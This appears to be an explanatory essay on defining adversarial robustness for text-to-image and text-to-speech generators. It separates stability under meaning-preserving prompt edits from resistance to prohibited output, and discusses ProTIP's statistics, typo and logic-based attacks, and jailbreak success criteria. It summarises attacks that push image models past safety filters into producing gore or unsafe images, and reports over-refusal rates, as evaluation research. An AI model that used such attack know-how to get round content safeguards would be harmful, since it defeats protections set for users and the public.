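# Defining adversarial robustness for text-to-image and text-to-speech models

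## From classifiers to generators: what the definition has to cover

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers developed the idea for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion instead produce a new picture from a prompt, and text-to-speech models produce a new recording from a script and a sample of someone's voice. People use the term "adversarial robustness" for these models in at least two senses, neither of which quite matches its meaning for classifiers.

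### The classifier definition

Take a photograph x of a cat, whose correct label y is "cat", and a classifier f that returns a label for any image. An adversary may add a small change δ to the pixels. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, give the usual condition in compact form: the adversary succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from y while δ stays inside a permitted set, and a common choice of that set is

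‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range. The images within this limit make up the "norm ball" around x, and the classifier is robust at x if it returns "cat" for all of them.

This definition specifies a correct answer (the label y), a bound on the adversary (the ball), and a test of failure that requires no judgement, because a computer only has to check whether two labels match.

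The bound assumes that small changes, under the researcher's chosen measure of distance, do not alter the true class of the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, states this assumption explicitly. It is easy to overlook because it is so plausible for photographs. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel has changed by 3%, so a new label must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm ball poorly represents what real attackers do, but they defend it on the ground that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly also fail against more realistic attacks.

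Once the correct answer, the bound and the test are fixed, researchers can ask several precise questions: whether any change inside the ball causes a failure, how large the ball can grow before one does, how bad the worst error is, and what share of the ball fails. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sets out these four versions and adapts the last, which replaces the worst case with a probability, for image generators.

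Most papers on classifiers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Nobody can search the whole ball exactly, so researchers use a strong attack to approximate the worst case. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could only lower it. Random testing can't replace an attack because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

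Adversarial robustness is a well-defined problem for image classifiers, but not a solved one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 186 defended models in RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with the 8/255 bound, the most robust of 98 models labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about language models, calls even such "toy" problems largely unsolved after a decade of work. But the field did have a clear goal, a simple bound and an obvious metric, so two groups could at least agree on who had done better.

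### Conditional generators

A conditional generator is a model that takes an input c and draws an output at random from a distribution G(c) that depends on c. Each run produces one output, y. Zhang and colleagues formalise image models this way, as a map from prompts to probability distributions over images rather than to single images.

Most of the image models in this literature are diffusion models, whose randomness comes from the noise they start with. As *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) describes the process, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The model then draws a block of random Gaussian noise and removes the noise step by step, with the encoded prompt steering each step, until a compact representation of a picture is left. A decoder expands that representation into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture. A setting called the guidance scale trades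 faithfulness to the text against variety among the pictures, so G(c) depends on the user's settings as well as on the trained weights.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that such models typically use the text encoder from CLIP, a separate model trained to match texts with images, without training it further. This matters for robustness because the encoder's errors pass to the rest of the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity to typing errors found in earlier studies to weak text encoders.

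OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes another design, an image generator embedded in a general-purpose chat model. It accepts images as well as text, so c may contain an image. The notation G(c) is useful because it applies to all these designs, and a definition of robustness should not have to change with the architecture.

Users rarely use a generator on its own. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, observed that publicly accessible image models typically come with a safety checker, and commercial services have since added more layers. OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, from April 2026, describes classifiers that refuse some requests before they reach the generator, and a separate reasoning model that then checks any input images and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5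 System Card*, from September, describes the same foundations with additional safeguards. A system is the generator together with the filters around it. It is also a conditional generator, with refusal as an additional possible output. But a claim about the generator does not carry over to the system, or vice versa. A generator that readily produces gore can be part of a system that almost never shows any, and anyone who downloads the generator's weights can run it without the filters.

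The input to a speech model has two parts, a text t and a reference recording r of the voice to imitate. The model converts the text into a representation of the sounds to be spoken, extracts from the recording the features that make the voice recognisable, and generates a waveform from both. So c is the pair (t, r), and G(t, r) is a distribution over recordings. The output should contain the words of t in the voice of r, but this leaves much unspecified. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) lists prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech), speaker identity and acoustic conditions among the things a speech synthesiser has to model. Where the model samples its output, two runs on the same script and voice can differ in pace and intonation, and both can be good readings.

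### A red ball on the grass

Suppose someone gives an image model the prompt "a red ball on the grass", and a researcher wants to apply the classifier definition.

The prompt "a red ball on grass" has endlessly many correct outputs. The ball may be a beach ball or a cricket ball, the grass a lawn or a meadow, the view from above or from ground level. There is therefore no single picture y to compare the output against. Han and colleagues make the related point that metrics that score an output by its overlap with a reference give only indirect evidence when many different outputs could be valid. The researcher can replace the label with a question, such as "does this picture show a red ball on grass?", but a person or another model has to answer it and will sometimes be wrong.

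The norm ball assumes that a small change to the input keeps the true class, and this assumption is false for text. The obvious analogue of a small pixel change is a small change in spelling, but changing one letter can change what a prompt means. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "a red ball" becoming "a red bell", after which the model should draw a bell. In another of their examples, a single letter turns "dog" into "daog", and the picture should stay the same. "A crimson ball lying on the lawn" differs from the original "red ball" prompt by many letters but means nearly the same. A limit on the number of changed letters therefore allows some changes that should alter the output and excludes some rewordings that should not.

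Carlini and colleagues warned that the right measure of distance depends on the task. In malware, for example, the size of an edit to a program hardly matters as long as the program still does its damage. Edits to a prompt should preserve its meaning, but nobody can measure changes in meaning as well as changes in pixels.

The remaining option is the mechanical test, but randomness complicates it. Running the same prompt twice produces different pictures, so a rule that counts any change in output as a failure would fail every image model, even without an adversary. Fixing the starting noise makes the output repeatable, but then the test covers only one draw from G(c), while users receive draws from the whole distribution.

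The comparison has to be between two distributions, G(c) and G(c′), where c′ is the changed prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this fundamentally harder than checking a label. For example, suppose misspelling a prompt causes a serious drop, from 90% to 60%, in how often the model draws a proper red ball. A researcher who generates one picture from each prompt will see a good picture from the original and a bad one from the misspelling only 36% of the time. In 58% of such trials the two pictures are equally good or equally bad, and in the remaining 6% the misspelling seems to have helped. Telling the two distributions apart takes many pictures per prompt, and each one takes computing time.

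The classifier definition fails for speech in a slightly different way. If the script is "a red ball on the grass", the correct words are known in advance and a transcript of the output can be checked against them, but there is no single correct delivery. If "ball" is changed to "bell", the model should say "bell". The reference recording is a continuous signal, much like an image, so a norm ball around it makes mathematical sense. However, it is unclear whether the words, the voice, or both should stay the same when the recording changes slightly.

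### Two properties under one name

Once the label has gone, "the model still does the right thing" splits into two separate requirements.

Stability means that small, meaning-preserving changes to the input leave the output's meaning and quality unchanged. This property follows the classifier definition more closely, and it is what Zhang and colleagues mean by robustness. Resistance to prohibited output means that no input the adversary may use raises the probability of prohibited output above a stated limit. *DiSCO* (2026) uses "robustness" in this second sense. Its review of the adversarial robustness of text-to-image models covers prompts that elicit sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures, but not spelling mistakes.

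*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also treats robustness as resistance to attack, and measures it by attack success rate, with a lower rate meaning greater robustness. It tests models after an intervention meant to suppress chosen content, using an existing attack in a black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The success rate fell from 58.08% to 25.21% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 56.34% to 19.78% on Infinity-8B, a different type of model. These figures don't measure whether either model copes with a typo. No common standard in the field requires papers to say which property they have measured.

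The two properties also differ in logical form. Stability relates two inputs, c and c′, because what the model should do with c′ depends on c, whereas resistance applies to each input by itself. Rando and colleagues draw this contrast between image classifiers and language models with safety rules. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, because the right answer changes too, but a language model with safety rules should not produce harmful output for any input. A bound on the size of the change is therefore natural for image classifiers but looks arbitrary for these language models.

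Han and colleagues define robustness more broadly, as the persistence of a specified property under a defined perturbation or shift in the data. Stability fits this definition well, but resistance fits it awkwardly, because an adversary can write a prompt from scratch without perturbing anything.

A model can have one property without the other. Imagine that a developer wants no graphic violence from an image model.

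- One model draws whatever anyone asks for and copes well with bad spelling. "A red ball on the gras" gives the usual ball on the usual lawn, and a request for a gory battle gives gore. It is stable and not resistant.
- Another learned only from children's picture books and cannot produce a wound for any prompt, but the missing letter in "gras" turns the lawn into a sheet of glass. It is resistant and not stable.
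- A model that loses the lawn over a typo and also draws gore on request is neither.
- The picture-book model, once its makers have cured it of the trouble with spelling, is both.

Improving stability does not automatically improve resistance, and can even reduce it. If a generator handles unusual wording better than the filter in front of it, some requests will pass the filter and still produce the picture the filter was meant to block.

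### Usefulness and the adversary

A model that returns the same blank image for every prompt is perfectly stable, because changing the prompt never changes the output, and perfectly resistant, because a blank image breaks no rule. A speech model that always returns ten seconds of silence does equally well. Rando and colleagues make the same complaint about language models, that a defence that refuses every request is safe but useless.

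The classifier definition avoids this difficulty because it counts only correct predictions. An attack cannot change the output of a classifier that labels every image "cat", but on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories, that classifier is right only 10% of the time, so its robust accuracy is 10%. For generators, a definition of either property needs a separate usefulness condition: on a stated set of ordinary inputs, the model's outputs must fulfil the request at a stated rate and quality. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and Zhang, 2025) includes a similar condition in its aims, requiring a defence to maintain image quality for harmless prompts.

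Making a model more robust can make it less useful, even for classifiers, where both properties are well defined. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 5.9 percentage points above the most robust one. For the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI (2025) reported both policy violations and wrong refusals on a test set made from thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, 4.5% of results violated policy, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, violations fell to 2.9% and wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. The prompts came from testers, so ordinary users may see quite different rates. Refusal rates also miss part of usefulness, since a system that accepted every request and returned bad pictures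 would get a perfect score.

Both properties also need a threat model, which describes who is trying to break the model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues apply the same division to generative models. The goal is what the adversary wants, such as any bad picture at all or a recording of one particular sentence in one particular person's voice. Capabilities are what the adversary may do, such as write any prompt, try it a hundred times, or supply the reference recording. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, meaning the weights and internals, to black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs only. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey area between the two and a "no-box" adversary who cannot query the model at all. Carlini and colleagues require all three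 parts because a robustness claim without them is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since some adversary is always strong enough to rewrite the weights. They also hold that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the defence works. Stability is a partial exception because the person who alters the prompt may have no goal. Zhang and colleagues count honest typing errors among the changes that matter, and their framework replaces the adversary with a probability distribution over such errors.

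## Stability: when a changed prompt should give the same result

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed definition of stability for image models. Their framework, ProTIP, scores a model between 0 and 1 on a single prompt. The score is the probability that a random typing error, of a kind that keeps the prompt's meaning, leaves the distribution of images unchanged. In symbols,

R(x) = Σ I(x′) · Pr(x′), summed over every x′ with s(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ.

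Here x is the original prompt and x′ is an edited one. Pr(x′) is the probability that the random process produces that edit. T is CLIP's text encoder, and s measures the similarity of two encoded texts. An edit counts as keeping the meaning if its similarity to the original is at least γ. I(x′) is 1 if the edited prompt gives the same distribution of images as the original, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.85 therefore means that 85% of the random edits that keep the meaning leave the distribution of images unchanged. This is true only if the probabilities of the edits that pass the similarity check add up to 1, so in practice the tester discards the other edits and draws again.

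The tester chooses what share of the prompt's words to change, such as 10%, and applies one of five kinds of small error at random: inserting a letter, replacing one, swapping two, deleting one, or hitting a neighbouring key. For "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass", the examples include "daog" for "dog", "rad" for "red", "garss" for "grass", "bll" for "ball" and "whote" for "white".

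The score applies to only one prompt, so a model can do well on one caption and badly on the next. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide by one of ProTIP's creators, calls such a score local. The global version averages these scores over the inputs the model will actually receive.

To get a yes-or-no answer, a tester also needs a verification target, made up of a required score b and a permitted error rate σ. With b = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, the tester must be 95% confident that at least 80% of the edits make no difference. The tester can't compute R(x) exactly because there are too many possible edits to try, and each edit can be judged only from a sample of the images the model could produce. ProTIP therefore uses an outer loop to sample edits and an inner loop to sample images for each edit.

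### Judging one edit

The inner loop uses the CLIP score, which measures how similar a text and an image are. CLIP encodes both, and the score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the encodings, with negative values set to zero. The tester generates one set of images from the original prompt and another from the edited prompt, then scores both sets against the original prompt. If the model handles "daog" correctly, the second set should match "dog" as well as the first.

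A one-sided hypothesis test compares the two sets of scores. The null hypothesis is that the scores do not differ, and the alternative is that the edited prompt's images score lower. The edit fails if the test rejects the null hypothesis; otherwise, the edit passes.

Zhang and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and to detect a drop of half a standard deviation 70% of the time. This takes up to 59 images from each prompt. To save computing time, they check the results at five points, the first after about 12 images per prompt. They stop early if the scores are already clearly lower, or if the difference is so small that a significant result has become unlikely. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, so the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis must be higher. It is between 2.07 and 2.18 standard errors, depending on the stage, compared with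 1.64 for a test with a single check.

Stopping early saves a lot of work. In one experiment with 400 edits to a single prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 edits passed, 246 of them at the first check. The test ended before the final stage for 97% of the edits that passed and 68% of those that failed.

A pass means only that the test found no drop, and there may still have been one. Suppose every edit to a prompt lowered the scores by exactly half a standard deviation. The test would miss 30% of these drops, so the prompt would score about 0.3 when its true score is zero.

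### How many edits are enough

Suppose the tester decides in advance to try 200 edits, and 170 of them pass. The estimated score is 170/200 = 0.85, but another 200 edits would give a slightly different figure. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no results is likely to stray from the true value. In its one-sided form, with 95% confidence, the true score is at least

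0.85 − √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 200) ) = 0.85 − 0.087 ≈ 0.76.

The prompt meets a target of 0.75 and misses a target of 0.80. Its true score may well be above 0.80, but 200 edits are too few to establish that. With the same pass rate, the tester would need about 600 edits.

Hoeffding's inequality holds when the number of edits is fixed beforehand. ProTIP checks the bound after every edit and stops as soon as the bound reaches the target. This saves work, but it lets the tester stop during a lucky run. Someone who tosses a fair coin and may stop whenever heads are ahead will almost always be able to report a majority of heads. The inequality limits the chance of error at each check, but the chance of an error in at least one of hundreds of checks can be much higher.

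Zhang and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which holds at every sample size simultaneously. Its margin after n edits is

ε = √( [0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ)/1.8] / n ).

A bound that allows stopping at any time is looser than one that fixes the number of edits in advance. The table below gives both bounds at 95% confidence for a prompt on which 85% of edits pass, calculated with natural logarithms.

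| Edits tried | Edits passed | Lower bound if the number was fixed in advance | Lower bound if the tester may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 600 | 510 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2,440 | 2,074 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

So 170 passes out of 200 no longer meet even the target of 0.75 once the tester may stop early.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the published experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5 met a target of 0.8 after 70 to 100 edits. Hoeffding's inequality uses natural logarithms, and with these the adaptive bound cannot reach 0.8 within 100 edits at any confidence level, even if every edit passes. At 95% confidence, it needs at least 146 straight passes. A derivation in their appendix uses base-10 logarithms, which would shrink the margin at 100 edits from 0.24 to 0.16 and may explain the discrepancy. If the experiments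 used the same formula, they tested too few edits for the confidence claimed. The definition would still hold, but verification would take considerably more computation than the paper suggests.

Both bounds also account only for the error from sampling edits. They apply to the share of edits that pass the CLIP-score test, so if the test misjudges individual edits, sampling more of them won't correct that. The bounds also don't cover prohibited output, which needs separate certificates.

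### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, a faster related model, on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They left out commercial models because the method needs so many images. To check their estimates, they approximated the true score for one prompt by using 1,000 edits of it and many more images per edit. The estimates approached that value from below, as a lower bound should. Raising the share of misspelled words from 10% to 20% lowered the score enough for the example prompt to miss its target.

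The example prompt, on which 347 of 400 edits passed, seems to have been easy. Over 36 random prompts on the same model, the test flagged an average of about 103 edits per prompt as failures before its final stage. If each prompt again received 400 edits, the average score was below 0.75, so many prompts would have missed a target of 0.8. The averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL-Turbo were about 108 and 112 failures. Results varied much more between prompts than between models, so a ranking of models based on a handful of prompts would not be very reliable.

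The same study compared three spelling and grammar correctors that edit the prompt before it reaches the generator, which can make the whole system more stable but not the generator itself. All three could raise the score, and a simple tool called Autocorrect did best overall.

### Random errors and chosen ones

ProTIP measures how often accidental changes to a prompt cause trouble, not whether an adversary could cause it. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely admissible misspellings, and exactly one of them, with a single wrong letter, ruins the picture. An accidental misspelling would then have a 0.1% chance of ruining the picture, but an adversary could deliberately choose the one that does.

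- The worst-case version of robustness asks whether any failure exists. One does, so the model is not robust on this prompt.
- The closest-failure version asks how far the nearest failure is from the original. The answer is one letter, the smallest distance possible.
- The probabilistic version gives a score of 0.999.

If one misspelling in a thousand causes a failure, a careless typist will rarely trigger it, but an attacker who can try every misspelling will always find it. Zhao therefore links worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. By that division, ProTIP's score doesn't measure adversarial robustness in the strict sense, and a high score doesn't rule out a successful attack.

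The score also depends on which errors the tester considers likely. ProTIP's insertion edit picks a letter from the alphabet at random, but people who type on phones make different mistakes from people who type on keyboards, and neither group inserts letters uniformly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the true distribution of errors is rarely known. They propose to consider a whole set of possible distributions and report the lowest score that any of them gives. They prove that

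worst-case robustness ≤ robustness under the least favourable distribution ≤ robustness under any one distribution in the set.

If the set contains every distribution, the least favourable one puts all its weight on the most damaging change, and the first two quantities become equal. In the example above, the score would fall from 0.999 to 0. Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but the ordering does not depend on anything specific to pixels, so it should apply to prompts too. Using a set of distributions gives testers an intermediate option when they can say roughly, but not exactly, what mistakes people make.

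Before ProTIP, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, searched for the edited prompt whose image distribution differs most from the original's, within a limit on the size of the edit. They allowed typing errors, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings, and needed only black-box access. The typing errors changed two to three characters on average, in prompts of about ten words. Three human raters judged how well the pictures fitted the original prompt. On Stable Diffusion, the researchers counted between 77% and 84% of the typing attacks as successful with their most effective search, depending on the collection of prompts. These rates are somewhat higher because they exclude cases where the edited prompt gave a clearly better picture.

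These rates are compatible with a ProTIP score of 0.75 or 0.85, because Gao and colleagues chose their errors to damage the output. The models are also several generations old, and neither set of results shows how current commercial systems handle misspelled prompts.

### When two distributions count as the same

Taken literally, ProTIP's definition would give almost every prompt a score near zero. It requires the distribution of images to be "unchanged", but a misspelled word usually changes the encoded prompt a little, so the two distributions will differ at least slightly, perhaps in the average shade of the grass.

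The hypothesis test hides this difficulty by replacing "the same" with "not detectably worse", because the drop a test can detect depends on the number of images. ProTIP's test has a 70% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation with 59 images per prompt. The number required grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a drop a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many images, or nearly 1,500 per prompt, for the same chance. An edit that causes this smaller drop will usually pass with 59 images and usually fail with 1,500. This is a flaw in a standard, since a tester who uses more images would report a lower score for the same model.

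One repair is to define an edit as failing if it lowers the average CLIP score by more than a fixed tolerance. The number of images would then affect only the tester's confidence in the result. Someone would have to choose and justify the tolerance, but testers using the present method already make a similar choice implicitly when they fix the sample size.

A simpler alternative is to report the relative change in the average CLIP score without giving a verdict. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, typing errors lowered the average from 27.6 to 23.2 on one set of prompts, a fall of 16%, and by 21% to 22% on three others. Using more images makes such a figure more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But the scale has no natural meaning. The unedited prompts, whose pictures were presumably good, scored only 25 to 29 out of a nominal 100. A 16% fall could mean either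 that the ball turned slightly orange in every picture or that it vanished from some of them.

Both measures also check only whether the pictures fit the original prompt. Suppose "a red ball on the grass" produces many kinds of ball and lawn, while a misspelled version produces the same beach ball on the same lawn every time. The distribution has changed drastically, but the edit passes because each picture still fits the prompt. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that style and background don't affect the result, since users mostly want a picture that fits the text. This is reasonable, but it means the test checks a weaker property than the one in the formula.

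Gao and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that directly compares two sets of images after a neural network has encoded them. It can detect a loss of variety, but it also detects harmless changes, so it measures a different property rather than measuring the same one more accurately.

### When two prompts mean the same

Every definition of stability needs a rule for which edits should not change the image. ProTIP sets this rule with CLIP's text encoder and a threshold γ. Zhang and colleagues give no value for γ and refer instead to a separate method for choosing one. A stricter threshold excludes more of the damaging edits, so it will tend to raise the score.

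A deeper problem with using CLIP here is that it can filter out the failures the test should find. Suppose the encoder misreads "daog" and places the edited prompt far from the original. The similarity falls below γ, so the tester discards the edit as a change of meaning. But if the image model uses the same encoder or a close relative, as Stable Diffusion does, it will also misread "daog" and draw the wrong animal.

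The opposite mistake is also possible. In a long prompt, replacing "ball" with "bell" may barely move the encoding, so the test keeps the edit. The model then draws a bell, the CLIP score falls, and the test counts a correct response as a failure. The first mistake makes a model look more stable than it is and the second makes it look less stable, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. CLIP also scores the images, so a weakness in CLIP can affect both which edits are chosen and how the resulting images are scored. Gao and colleagues noted a related problem: their search could fool the CLIP model that measures success instead of the image generator. They used one version of CLIP to guide the search and another, closely related, to score the results.

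In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) forbid edits that create a new English word, a rule that can be checked with a dictionary and doesn't depend on CLIP's encodings. This excludes "bell" for "ball". It would also exclude "rad" for "red", one of ProTIP's examples, and "read" for "red", which Gao and colleagues used as a sound-alike spelling, although most readers would recognise both as slips. The rule allows "bll", which could stand for ball, bell, bill or bull, even though only the prompt's mention of a dog playing with it on the grass suggests a ball.

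Whole-word changes are harder still. Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave them out because they so often alter the meaning, and they cite an earlier study of attacks on language models in which 56.5% of the changed sentences no longer meant the same. (Speech adds a further complication, since a speech model may be right to read a misspelled script exactly as written.)

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to add or replace words in prompts such as "A photo of a bat", while keeping the name of the object. They counted a change as successful if a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the named object in the picture. They reported success on 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, compared with 79.2% and 41.4% for random changes.

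But many of the new prompts asked for something different. For example, "A photo of a bat and a ball" made Stable Diffusion draw a baseball bat instead of the animal, but most people would also take "bat" in that prompt to mean a baseball bat. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the short prompts and their altered versions was only 0.72. When Du and colleagues dropped their limits on fluency and meaning for the long prompts, the attack's success rate rose from 81.2% to 91.3% and similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.37. Part of the success rate therefore reflects how far the attack could move from the original request. The study did find real faults, including prompts for two animals that produced a single hybrid, but the 91.1% figure does not measure how often Stable Diffusion fails when a changed prompt keeps the same meaning.

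### Testing with logic instead of typing errors

Logic offers a way to obtain prompts with the same meaning without measuring similarity. Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLogic*, borrow the idea from software testing. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still test a sine program by checking that it gives the same result for x and π − x. Similarly, "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat" should give pictures with the same contents, and the tester can compare the two pictures without knowing what a correct one looks like.

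Shen and colleagues wrote 800 pairs of prompts from templates and ran them on two models, Flux.dev and DALL·E 3. An object detector listed the things in each picture and, where the prompt specified positions, checked their arrangement. Overall, 65% of the pairs disagreed, 59% for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL·E 3. The rate depended on the type of equivalence:

| Type of equivalence | What changes between the two prompts | Pairs that disagreed |
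|---|---|---|
| Distributive | An item is shared across a group or repeated for each member | 86% |
| Associative | The grouping of three items | 73% |
| De Morgan | The place of "not" around "and" or "or" | 59% |
| Commutative | The order of the items | 54% |
| Complement | A double negative replaces a plain statement | 52% |

These rates may overstate instability because the study doesn't control for disagreement between pictures from the same prompt. It compares only one picture from each prompt. Suppose a model asked for a cat and a dog draws an extra dog 30% of the time, whatever the word order. One picture will have the extra dog and the other won't in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. The model is unreliable, but changing the word order doesn't change its distribution of images. To isolate the effect of wording, the tester would have to subtract the rate of disagreement between pictures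 from identical prompts.

Logically equivalent prompts can also have more than one correct picture. Shen and colleagues recognised this for "a cat or a dog", where a cat alone and a dog alone are both right, and rewrote their templates to avoid it. But their De Morgan templates still include prompts like "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog", which is true if there is a cat, a dog or both, so two correct pictures can show different animals. The prompts are also convoluted, and some of the failures may come from sentences that people would struggle with too. The simplest prompts, which join items with "and" and specify no positions, had a rate of 21% on Flux.dev.

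The object detector is a smaller worry, because Shen and colleagues inspected random samples of ten flagged pairs and found about 90% of the disagreements genuine. This checks for false alarms but not disagreements the detector missed. Even with these reservations, the approach finds errors that spelling tests cannot, such as objects that switch sides, and it doesn't need a CLIP score.

### Making the text encoder more stable

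If weak text encoders cause much of the trouble with misspelled prompts, a better encoder should help. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP text encoders to give misspelled text nearly the same encoding that the original CLIP gives the correctly spelled version. The encodings of ordinary text barely change, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the rest of the image model.

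They first tested the new text encoder on sorting news articles by topic, a task with clear right answers. When an attacker could change one character, accuracy rose from 44.5% with the old encoder to 63.3% with the new one, while accuracy on unaltered text stayed at about 78%. They then put the new encoders into SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and attacked the prompts using only the text encoder. At every size of edit they tried, the pictures matched the original captions better than before, as measured by CLIP score. They computed the scores with a separate CLIP model so that the encoders being tested weren't used to evaluate their own results.

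These results support the view that the encoder is partly responsible, but they don't show that it is the only cause. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same shift in the encoded text, attacks on the rest of the generation process did more damage than attacks on the encoder.

The training also showed that too much stability can make a model less accurate. CLIP can name the object in a photograph by comparing the image with texts such as "a photo of a dog", so changes to the text encoder affect how well it recognises images. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the encoder to give nearly the same output after any one-character edit, CLIP's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. When they excluded edits that create new English words, it fell only to about 73%. The unrestricted training probably made the encoder treat different words as the same. An encoder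 that gives the same output for "ball" and "bell" is stable under that spelling change, but an image generator that uses it can't reliably draw the object the user asked for.

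## Prohibited output: what counts as a success for the adversary

An image model that copes with every misspelling may still draw gore for anyone who asks. Resistance to prohibited output puts a limit on how likely that is. A generator G is resistant if, for every input c in the set C of inputs the adversary may use,

Pr[ s(y) = 1 ] ≤ δ, with y drawn from G(c).

Here s is the success criterion, which equals 1 if the output y counts as a success for the adversary and 0 otherwise. δ is the highest probability of success that the tester will accept. The threat model defines the set C. For an image model, C might contain every text of up to 1,000 characters, and for a speech model it might contain every pair of a script and a reference recording. The same definition works for a whole system if G stands for the generator together with its filters.

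### Every input, and a small probability

Resistance, unlike stability, is defined without an original prompt to stay close to, because someone who wants gore can write any prompt. The definition also covers prompts that seem innocent, because it applies to every input in C whatever the user intended. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts of this kind, which an ordinary user could type by accident and which still lead to unsafe images. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) lists adversarial attacks and jailbreaks on image models as separate topics, and resistance corresponds to jailbreaks.

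The limit δ can rarely be zero. A diffusion model starts from random Gaussian noise, and any range of starting noise has some chance of being drawn. If even a narrow range leads to a prohibited image for one prompt in C, the probability of prohibited output is above zero. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that the same prompt can give a safe image with one random seed and an unsafe image with another. δ can be zero only if the system makes prohibited output impossible, for example by refusing every request.

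Testing can't establish that the rate of prohibited output is zero. If a tester draws 3,000 images from one prompt and none is prohibited, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate for that prompt is below about 0.1%. Even that rate may be less reassuring than it sounds, since an adversary who can draw 1,000 images from the prompt should expect to get one prohibited image.

*DiSCO* uses a much looser threshold. It treats a prompt as a remaining problem if the system returns an unsafe image at least half the time, so a prompt that produces one 40% of the time falls outside the definition. Its experiments score one image per prompt in each run rather than applying this threshold directly, so the 40% prompt would count as a success in 40% of runs.

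Many papers also replace "for every input" with an average over a list of prompts. As with random misspellings, the average can be low even when one prompt gives an adversary what they need. It also depends on the other prompts in the list. Doubling the list with prompts that never produce a prohibited image would halve the average without changing the model, whereas adding prompts can never lower the maximum.

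The average is still useful because a tester can estimate it from a sample. Nobody can try every prompt in C, so a search for bad prompts gives only a lower bound on the maximum. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept averages but require the tester to specify what is being averaged over. Their threat model for jailbreaks consists of a success criterion, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the adversary works. Two success rates are comparable only if all three match and both tests combine repeated attempts at the same request in the same way.

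### Three meanings of success

Papers use "attack success" for at least three different events:

- the output got past a filter
- the output is prohibited
- the output is prohibited and also matches what the adversary asked for.

Suppose a policy bans graphic gore, and an adversary wants a picture of a knight with open wounds on a drawbridge. The system returns a horse with a gaping wound in an empty field, and its filter lets the picture through. The adversary has succeeded by the first two criteria but failed by the third, because the picture has neither a knight nor a drawbridge. If the system had returned a grey smear instead, the attempt would have succeeded only by the first criterion.

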